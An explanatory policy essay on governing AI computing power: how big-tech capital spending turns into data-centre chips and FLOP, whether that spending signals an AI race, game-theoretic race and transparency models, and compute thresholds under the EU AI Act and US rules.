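# Governing investment in AI computing power while competition continues

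## How does money become AI computing power?

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT and Claude depend on large numbers of specialised chips, which companies install in warehouse-sized data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. The computing power these chips supply, usually called compute, is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people, and accounts for most of the spending. Because the chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, some policy researchers have proposed that governments monitor, direct or limit compute to influence how AI develops. Whether that could work while companies and states continue to compete depends first on how a company's money turns into running chips and how much of that process outsiders can see.

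Companies use compute for two broad purposes, training and inference. Training builds or improves a model, the program at the core of an AI system, by adjusting billions of internal numbers to make its outputs better. Inference runs a finished model, either for users or for the company's own work. The same chips can often do both.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. People often confuse the two, which are related as miles are to miles per hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total speed. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, released in 2022. A chip twice as fast as an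 H100 counts as two. The conversion ignores differences in memory and networking, so two fleets with the same rating can perform differently on real work.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. It excludes salaries, electricity and, importantly for AI, most of what a company pays to use someone else's computers.

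### From a financing plan to a running chip

Funding is the first stage of a build-out and the one outsiders see earliest. Listed companies tell investors at the start of the year roughly what they mean to spend, then revise the figure each quarter. The largest ones used to pay from their own earnings, but these are becoming too small to cover the spending. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, had gone from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, mainly because of investment in AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same three months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Epoch AI's *AI data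 centers* page had already reported in June that the combined capital spending of five large American companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in that quarter. Bond and share sales become public within days, but private loans and leases are harder to trace.

Developers next need land and electricity. A large data centre commonly takes a year or two to build, and a new grid connection can take longer, so some developers install their own gas turbines. Land purchases, planning permits and grid applications usually produce public records, and satellites can photograph the construction, so outsiders can learn about a site well before it does any computing. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta will start paying to lease the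 Louisiana project only in 2029 and the Texas project only in 2028. Fitzgerald says he does not know whether Meta's share will ever appear in its reported capital expenditure.

Companies order chips while the building is still under construction, or earlier, and their accounts can show spending commitments years ahead. Alphabet told investors that at the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering technical infrastructure, inventory, leases and energy, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Some of these commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The sum is about five times what Alphabet plans to spend on capital assets in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell from it how many chips are on order, what type they are or when they will arrive. Chip sellers' accounts help, but they lag behind shipments.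 Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips by the autumn of 2026, but according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, its latest accounts, which ran to July, recorded no Rubin sales.

Plans slip during installation. Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes its finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut did not reflect weaker demand. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft added 24 data centres in the same quarter. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That pace comes to about 2.25 million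 chips a year, but Jassy did not break the number down by type, and without the types nobody can convert it into FLOP/s. At this stage, outsiders mostly have to rely on indirect signs, such as rooftop cooling equipment or substation capacity.

Once the chips are running, outsiders can see very little of how they are used. The electricity company knows how much power a site draws, and the owner knows who has rented it. The user may not be the owner. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The operator divides the machines among large training runs, research experiments and inference, and can change the division from week to week. The best-known estimate of such a split is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It put the company's compute bill for that year at about $7 billion, of which some $5 billion went on research and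 development. Most of that $5 billion went on experiments and unreleased work, and a minority on the final training runs of models that reached the public. The balance has probably shifted towards inference since then. Amazon reported that the volume of text passing through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, all of which is inference, had grown nearly 17-fold in a year.

Investment in AI computing power is easiest to track in its early stages. A careful observer can follow the spending and construction fairly well, the chips approximately, and how the chips are used hardly at all.

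### How much companies spend, and how much capacity it adds

Four American companies account for much of the world's spending on AI computing power. The table shows their capital expenditure for July to September 2026 and their plans for the calendar year. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Chittum, and Fitzgerald compiled the rest.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
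| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarterly total is 84% higher than a year earlier. In January, the same companies' plans for 2026 totaled a little over $640 billion, so the forecasts were informative but about an eighth too low.

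The companies' own reports support these totals, though Amazon's capital spending has to be calculated. Its release gives operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. The difference implies capital spending of $210.7 billion, net of incentives and proceeds from equipment sales, which is consistent with a plan of $220 billion for a year in which spending was still rising. Alphabet's $51.355 billion appears in its cash-flow statement.

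Companies define capital expenditure differently. Meta's $34.9 billion includes principal payments on finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft's $45.2 billion falls to $39.4 billion if one counts only cash paid in the quarter, the figure in 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). For Amazon, Fitzgerald counts finance leases and gets $78.7 billion, while 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* gives $75.9 billion. With the narrower figures, the quarter's total is about $201.5 billion. The 4% gap hardly matters to an investor, but it would matter to a regulator who wrote a spending limit into law without saying which definition applied.

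An analyst at the data firm Visible Alpha expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). These estimates cover more than the four companies in the table.

Chinese totals are harder to assemble because state funds, telecoms operators and local governments pay for part of the build-out alongside private companies. A widely quoted Bank of America estimate from June 2025 put Chinese capital spending on AI that year at 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion), between a fifth and a quarter of Visible Alpha's $404 billion for the same year. The two figures do not cover the same kinds of spending, and the Chinese one predates any developments in 2026, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude.

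Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 reached the market in volume, the rate was about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The total stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, drawing more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That count includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, and it relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often unavailable. The record for the largest data centre has grown even faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

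Capacity has thus been growing faster than spending, at 150% a year against roughly 84 to 96%. The comparison is crude because the figures cover different companies and slightly different periods. But it is consistent with each new generation of chips doing more operations per dollar, which means a constant budget would still buy more compute each year.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

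training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Peak speed is what a chip could do if every part of it worked all the time. For an H100, it is about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision long standard in training. Lower-precision number formats roughly double it, so a peak speed means little unless the format is given. Real training runs well below peak because chips sit idle while data moves between them and because parts often fail in a cluster of thousands of chips. A reasonable round figure for the speed achieved in training is 40% of peak.

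Take 10,000 H100s running for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run comes to

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

At about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, the cluster draws about 10 megawatts. Over the run, it uses about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours and 21.6 million chip-hours. Assuming, for illustration, that a chip rents for two dollars an hour, the run costs about $43 million, less than a thousandth of what Alphabet spent on capital assets in one quarter.

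The formula treats chips and time as interchangeable. A company with a tenth of the chips could reach the same total in 900 days, though its model would be out of date by then. The data centre that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, according to Epoch AI. It could finish the example run in three days if it kept the same efficiency, which gets harder as clusters grow. Engineers who raise efficiency from 30% to 45% of peak performance get 50% more compute from the same hardware, with no change in the company's capital accounts.

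### Why equal spending buys unequal compute

Suppose two companies each report $50 billion of capital expenditure. The compute they end up with could easily differ by a factor of two.

Some of the difference lies in what they pay for chips. A company that buys from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit margin, while Google and Amazon can avoid part of it because they also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. Spending can also rise without adding computing power when other components become more expensive. About three quarters of Microsoft's third-quarter spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and Hood noted that this included higher costs for memory and storage.

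Selling custom chips also makes a company's capital spending understate the computing power it supplies. Google has begun selling complete TPU systems to other companies, and chips it holds for sale count as inventory rather than capital expenditure. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027.

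Buildings account for much of the rest. Of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure, about 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A company gets little compute for its money in a year when it is putting up data centres, and much more in the year it fills them with servers. Two firms with identical budgets can therefore be at different points in this cycle, so a single year's capital expenditure is a poor guide to how much compute either is adding.

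A good part of the spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, and it also buys many ordinary servers. Meta attributed the growth in its 2026 budget both to its Superintelligence Labs, which develop its most advanced models, and to its core business of social media and advertising, but gave no figure for either. The core business also uses AI chips to choose posts and target advertisements, so even a full list of Meta's hardware would not show how much of it is used for frontier research.

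Finally, the company that pays for the chips may not be the one that uses them. OpenAI and Meta were among the customers that signed new agreements with Amazon's cloud division in the third quarter. The cost of the hardware behind any computing power they rent there is part of Amazon's capital expenditure, even though Meta also reports a large capital budget of its own.

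## What does heavy spending on compute tell a rival?

Amazon's competitors know that it plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, but not how much of that will go on computers for its customers and how much on trying to build better models than theirs. A race signal is an observable act from which a rival infers that a competitor is trying to get or stay ahead. A new data centre should count as one only if a company without that ambition would not have built it.

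### When an act is informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can recognise able applicants when anyone can claim to be able. If able people find a diploma easier to earn, the less able may decide it isn't worth the effort, and the diploma then reveals ability even if the course taught nothing useful. But even a very demanding diploma reveals nothing if it is equally hard for everyone and brings everyone the same reward, because everyone then makes the same choice.

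Suppose a data centre costs a non-refundable $50 billion. A company convinced that it can build the leading model expects $80 billion back, a cloud company with a queue of customers expects $70 billion, and a company that only wants to look serious expects $30 billion. Only the first two build. A rival that sees the data centre being built can therefore rule out the third. If it originally thought the three equally likely, it now puts the chance that it faces a would-be leader at a half, up from a third. The amount spent does not help it tell the would-be leader from the cloud company.

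The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals get their meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest person. Indices are acts or facts that observers trust because they seem tied to the actor's capabilities or intentions. A promise to spend $100 billion is a signal, while a working substation is an index of capability that gives little evidence of intentions.

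In a 1997 article, James Fearon, another political scientist, compared two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs, which it bears now whatever happens later, or tie its hands, so that it suffers only if it backs down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added installment costs, which fall due in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender bears at once but can recover through its later actions. A data-centre commitment mixes all four. The money already spent is sunk, and the rent that Meta will owe in Louisiana from 2029 is an installment cost. A chief executive who announces a budget to shareholders ties the company's hands a little. The spending is also partly reducible, because the company can recover much of it by renting out the machines, and this makes it weak evidence that the company wants to race.

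Sunk costs are even less effective as reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be at least as willing to pay any upfront cost. Paying that cost therefore fails Spence's condition and doesn't distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one.

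Heavy spending can also deter rivals from entering the market. Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 how an established firm can use capacity to keep newcomers out. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 to supply, of which $1.40 is hardware and 60 cents is power and upkeep. A firm that has already bought the hardware gains from selling at any price above 60 cents, while a newcomer needs $2 to break even. The newcomer foresees a price war and stays out. This works only if the newcomer can see the investment and the firm cannot undo it. Buildings and grid connections meet these conditions better than chips, which their owner can resell and newer models soon outclass. In Dixit's model, the established firm never builds capacity that it would leave idle, so a data centre full of paying customers may still have been built partly to deter rivals.

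*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI. Most of its examples concern responsible development. Large investments in testing facilities count as sunk costs, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres count as installment costs. CSET's Dewey Murdick explained the need for such signals to Axios (2023), saying that others have little basis for trusting a developer that says "Trust me" but loses nothing by breaking its word. The report also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. A company that builds a data centre for its customers can alarm a foreign government without intending to.

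### Reaction to a rival, or demand from customers?

Dixit's theory predicts that one firm's heavy spending makes its rivals spend less. In an arms race it makes them spend more. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting, described the second case between the world wars with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' spending, and *dx/dt* is the rate at which *x* rises. The number *k* measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending, and *a* measures how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The term *g* covers whatever pushes spending up regardless of the rival. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, but for a cloud company *g* would mostly be customer demand.

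Suppose two companies each have a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10, with spending measured in billions of dollars a year. If both spend the same amount, x, their spending stops changing when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, which gives x = 50. At 60, each company's spending falls at a rate of 2 a year, and at 40 it rises at the same rate, so both settle at 50. If k is 0.6 instead, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 10, which is positive at any level of spending. Starting from 50, each budget reaches about 308 after ten years and keeps growing without limit. In the symmetric case, spending levels off only if k is less than a.

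An outsider cannot infer k from rising budgets. Two companies that ignore each other, with k = 0 and g = 25, also settle at 50. If customer demand then grows by half, their budgets rise to 75, just as the budgets of the companies with k = 0.3 do when their g grows by half, from 10 to 15. A chart of the two budgets looks the same in both cases.

A change that affects only one company is more useful. If g rises by 5 for the first company alone and there is no reaction, the first goes from 50 to 60 and the second stays at 50. With k = 0.3, the first goes to about 65.6 and the second to 59.4, even though the second company's customers want no more than before.

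Real changes in spending are seldom so easy to interpret. Fitzgerald records that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in the same round of results in which Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans. Microsoft's cut came from late deliveries, so an informed rival had nothing to react to, and the companies' differing plans are not good evidence against mutual reaction. A rival that saw only the headline figure would have inferred that Microsoft was retreating, although Microsoft expected its quarterly spending to rise from $45.2 billion to more than $50 billion, according to Chittum.

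Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Companies do stop to think, at the latest when money runs short. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% in a year, to $62.4 billion. The term *a* in Richardson's equations represents this sort of pressure, which may grow.

### Why companies say they spend, and what the figures show

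Executives mostly talk about customers. Andy Jassy told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon's cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' remarks to investors, found none from Amazon or Alphabet that quarter. But executives can easily say such things whatever their motives, and shareholders would rather hear about customers than about competing with a rival.

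Revenue is firmer evidence of demand. Chittum reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48% in a year and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, which is consistent with Amy Hood's remark that demand exceeded supply. Order books would help show how much customers have already committed to buy, but they are easy to misread. For instance, Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments are for what Alphabet has agreed to buy, so they don't directly measure what customers have agreed to buy from it.

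Strong cloud revenue does not rule out a race, because some of the customers are racing. When OpenAI rents more chips from Amazon to keep up with another developer, Amazon sees more demand. In Richardson's terms, OpenAI's response to a rival (k) becomes a reason for Amazon to spend that doesn't depend on Amazon's own rivals (g). *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) also describes a web of deals in which the same funds move between a few firms and reappear as demand. For example, cloud companies take equity stakes in AI developers that are large buyers of computing power.

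Announcements exaggerate the computing capacity that rivals will face. Kotak Neo, a stockbroker's guide for investors, says that companies planned to bring about 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity online in 2026, but that only 5 gigawatts was under construction. It attributes the gap to delays and cancellations, largely due to power-grid bottlenecks. The guide is a weak source for an exact ratio, but by its figures, a competitor that matched the announced plans would be preparing for more than twice the capacity then being built.

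Spending on data centres seems to serve more than one purpose. Meta uses AI chips to target advertisements, and Amazon also spends on ordinary servers. These examples are hard to reconcile with *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which takes the race for granted and says that companies and governments are putting almost $1 trillion into data centres "with a single goal: building transformative AI". *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) is more careful and calls the cloud companies' spending "partly defensive", since a company that holds back may lose customers and partnerships with AI developers.

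Goswami's version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. For a large firm, overspending costs money but falling behind could end the business, so heavy investment is the dominant choice. If this is right, rivals' spending influences a firm less than it seems to. A firm with a dominant choice makes it no matter what others do, so its k is close to zero. It would not speed up when a rival builds or slow down when a rival stops.

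Economists have begun to estimate how much of the spending is excessive. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models firms competing for a few dominant positions. Part of each firm's spending only improves its chances at its rivals' expense, so together they spend too much. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. Fortune (2026) describes related BIS modelling in which stronger competition raises spending until the sector's total payoff, after investment costs, could turn negative. These models assume that companies are in a race whose winners take most of the market, so they can estimate what such a race would cost but cannot establish that it is happening.

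To measure competitive pressure, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing a line of text. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Yet they concluded that AI companies invest too little, holding rivals' strategies fixed. A better model takes revenue from competitors, but its users gain more than the competitors lose, and the company that built it cannot charge for all of that gain. The result concerns spending on models, not on data centres, and buyers on OpenRouter switch more easily than most, but it shows that fierce competition does not necessarily make spending wasteful.

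On another reading, the spending mainly shows what companies believe about AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. They use the firms' planned spending to calculate how large a productivity boom the firms must expect. By Spence's reasoning, a bet of that size is good evidence that the firms' optimism is sincere. A rival can learn that well-informed people expect computing power to be very valuable, which may persuade it to invest even if it feels no threat.

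Overall, the evidence suggests that customer demand drives much of the spending and that fear of losing ground also contributes, though nobody has yet measured the effect of that fear separately for data centres. A rival that interprets the entire budget as an attempt to win a race is therefore overestimating how much of the spending serves that purpose.

### Capacity that can serve either purpose

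Overestimating may still be prudent for a rival that has more to fear than lost sales. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safe, its neighbour cannot be sure why and arms too, and both end up less secure. Jervis later argued that the problem is worst when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending.

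AI chips are hard to tell apart in just this way. Imagine a company with a million H100-equivalents, 800,000 of them serving customers and 200,000 doing training. If it moves half of the first group to training, it triples its training capacity without buying anything. In 30 days at 40% of peak speed, those 400,000 chips would supply

400,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP,

or about 13 times the 90-day training run on 10,000 chips worked through earlier. The company would have to turn customers away, and chips at scattered sites do not combine easily into one large run. Some rivals will take comfort from these obstacles. A defence ministry that has to plan years ahead may count all million chips.

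Governments may also treat a private company's capacity as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research on the Chinese military's response to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. If Chinese planners still think this way, they would count a data centre that Amazon builds for its retail and business customers as part of America's total computing power.

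The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that whether Beijing or Washington believes the other is ahead may matter more than who actually is. Its author fears that such a belief could lead to attacks on data centres, or to Chinese action against Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. The 2025 essay gives no example of spending figures alone bringing a government close to such a step. But it identifies why a harmless explanation for the spending may not calm anyone: wrongly trusting that explanation looks far worse than building more.

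### Would openness calm a race or speed it up?

The best-known formal model suggests that publishing more information would not help, even if rivals overestimate each other for lack of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

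A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
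|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If both teams have full information and the leader is ahead by a margin d with safety s, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it stayed behind. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than d/e, so the leader sets its safety at exactly d/e. Because both teams know the size of the lead, the leader takes less care when the race is close. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

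In this model, the risk under ignorance is never higher than in the other two cases, but ignorance doesn't guarantee safety. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. If ignorance isn't possible, openness can be safer than privacy, as in the table's second row. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and when capability counts for little, even the winner is often weak. Lower enmity makes the second-placed team less eager to overtake, so openness does less harm.

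In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can watch a rival and respond, or slow down on condition that the rival does too. Information can therefore tempt teams to cut safety, but it can't help them maintain mutual restraint.

The result changes when firms can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is great enough, even purely selfish firms can hold back, as long as each expects the other to notice and respond if it speeds up. Secrecy weakens that expectation, and the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to speed up. For example, if safety research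 moves at half the top speed of AI development, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

Other modellers doubt that shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player equally, so it does not affect their decisions about when to move, and firms rush ahead even when they expect to lose money. The disagreement is over whether a firm that slows down makes itself safer. If the rival will cause the same disaster anyway, slowing down does not help, and better information about the rival will not change that.

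Faster news can even get in the way of a mutual stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which firms that stop cannot restart. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops can't count on the other to follow promptly. As detection improves, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a small increase in transparency can destroy an agreement to stop immediately, and a large increase can restore it.

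Disclosure can also reveal more than the discloser intends. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that publishes proof that its system has a dangerous ability. Such abilities are found more often in advanced projects. Suppose that 30% of all projects have such a finding, and that 60% of those have passed a major milestone, against 20% of the rest. The warning would then raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory has passed the milestone from 32% to 60%. It would also make rushing look riskier, so whether the rival speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. A spending figure also suggests progress, but it gives the rival no reason for caution.

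A developer that learns it is behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simplified race pushed participants towards unsafe choices, though they took fewer risks when the possible danger to themselves was high. Their general appetite for risk explained little of their behaviour. The participants were not running companies, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

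All these models concern knowledge of a rival's progress, and spending is a poor guide to that. Listed companies already publish their totals, and requiring private developers and state programmes to do the same would chiefly show the smaller spenders how far behind they are. The totals would not show how much of the computing power trains new models, or whether a change of plan reflects ambition, customer demand or a late delivery. Those details might reassure a rival, but companies could easily misstate them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report on unreleased models, which would shorten the time in which a firm can speed up without its rivals knowing.

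## Is compute a good measure for deciding whom to oversee?

A regulator who wants to watch the companies building the most capable AI must first identify them. Capital spending is a poor guide because it also pays for robots and satellites. Several governments have turned instead to compute thresholds, amounts of computing power above which a rule applies. The claim that outsiders can find and count compute has held up fairly well, better than the claim that the compute used in training predicts what a model can do.

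### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute. It compares compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its holder can exclude others from it, whether it can be measured, and how few companies supply it. The paper rates compute high on all four and no other input high on any.

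Large clusters are hard to hide. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. The largest sites have since grown more than tenfold. But a determined owner could build one underground, and finding a building doesn't reveal what runs inside it.

Access to computing power can be restricted because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and while one company is using a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. Algorithms are much harder to restrict once they have been leaked or published, because copying them costs almost nothing. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

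Chips are also easier to measure than the other inputs. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, which gives a ceiling on how many FLOP a company could have performed. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. But the ceiling is loose because real training runs well below peak speed, so an exact total has to come from the developer's records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and American rules both relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

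Finally, very few companies can make the chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung had the rest. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

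Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and his colleagues wrote, and it now competes with chips designed by Google and Amazon. But TSMC makes the chips for all three, so manufacturing is still concentrated. A rule that binds ASML or TSMC affects almost every AI developer in the world. Such a rule needs the cooperation of the Dutch or Taiwanese government, so the concentration is more useful to a coalition of states than to any one of them.

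### What governments could do with it, and the dangers

Sastry and colleagues proposed using these properties for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing powerful AI. Governments could require developers and cloud companies to report very large training runs, keep an international register of AI chips, or make cloud companies check their biggest customers' identities, as banks do.

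Allocation means directing chips to some users rather than others. A government might subsidise researchers who work on defences against AI misuse, spread capacity among regions, or pool chips in a joint international project. It could also try to change the overall pace of AI progress.

Enforcement can be as ordinary as fining a company that breaks the rules or refusing to supply it with chips. More novel proposals would build the rules into the hardware. Designers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble the chips into a large cluster. A chip might need a licence that a regulator renews remotely, and slow down or stop if the licence lapses. Under the most drastic proposal, a large training run would start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than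 one person. Sastry and his colleagues called these mechanisms speculative and disagreed about which were desirable.

They also discussed at length what could go wrong. People now do much of their work, shopping and talking on computers, so a system for monitoring computation could be used to monitor them. Reports to a regulator could leak, and a rival that learned how much compute a developer used for training would know how much it must spend to catch up. Central control over a resource this important could help a government suppress dissent, or help large companies capture their regulator and shut out competitors. A remote off-switch would also be a target for hackers.

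Their main safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing from oversight. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. A rule confined to those chips would not apply to anyone's laptop. That answers the privacy worry reasonably well for the laws now in place, under which a handful of companies must provide documents. It does much less to address the worry about concentrated power, because whoever controls the few chips that matter for frontier AI holds most of that power.

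### What the laws count

The European Union set the lowest of the main thresholds, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

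The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would use three times the compute set by the European threshold. The same cluster would need more than nine months to reach 10^26, the threshold that American lawmakers prefer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used that threshold for reporting to the federal government from 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

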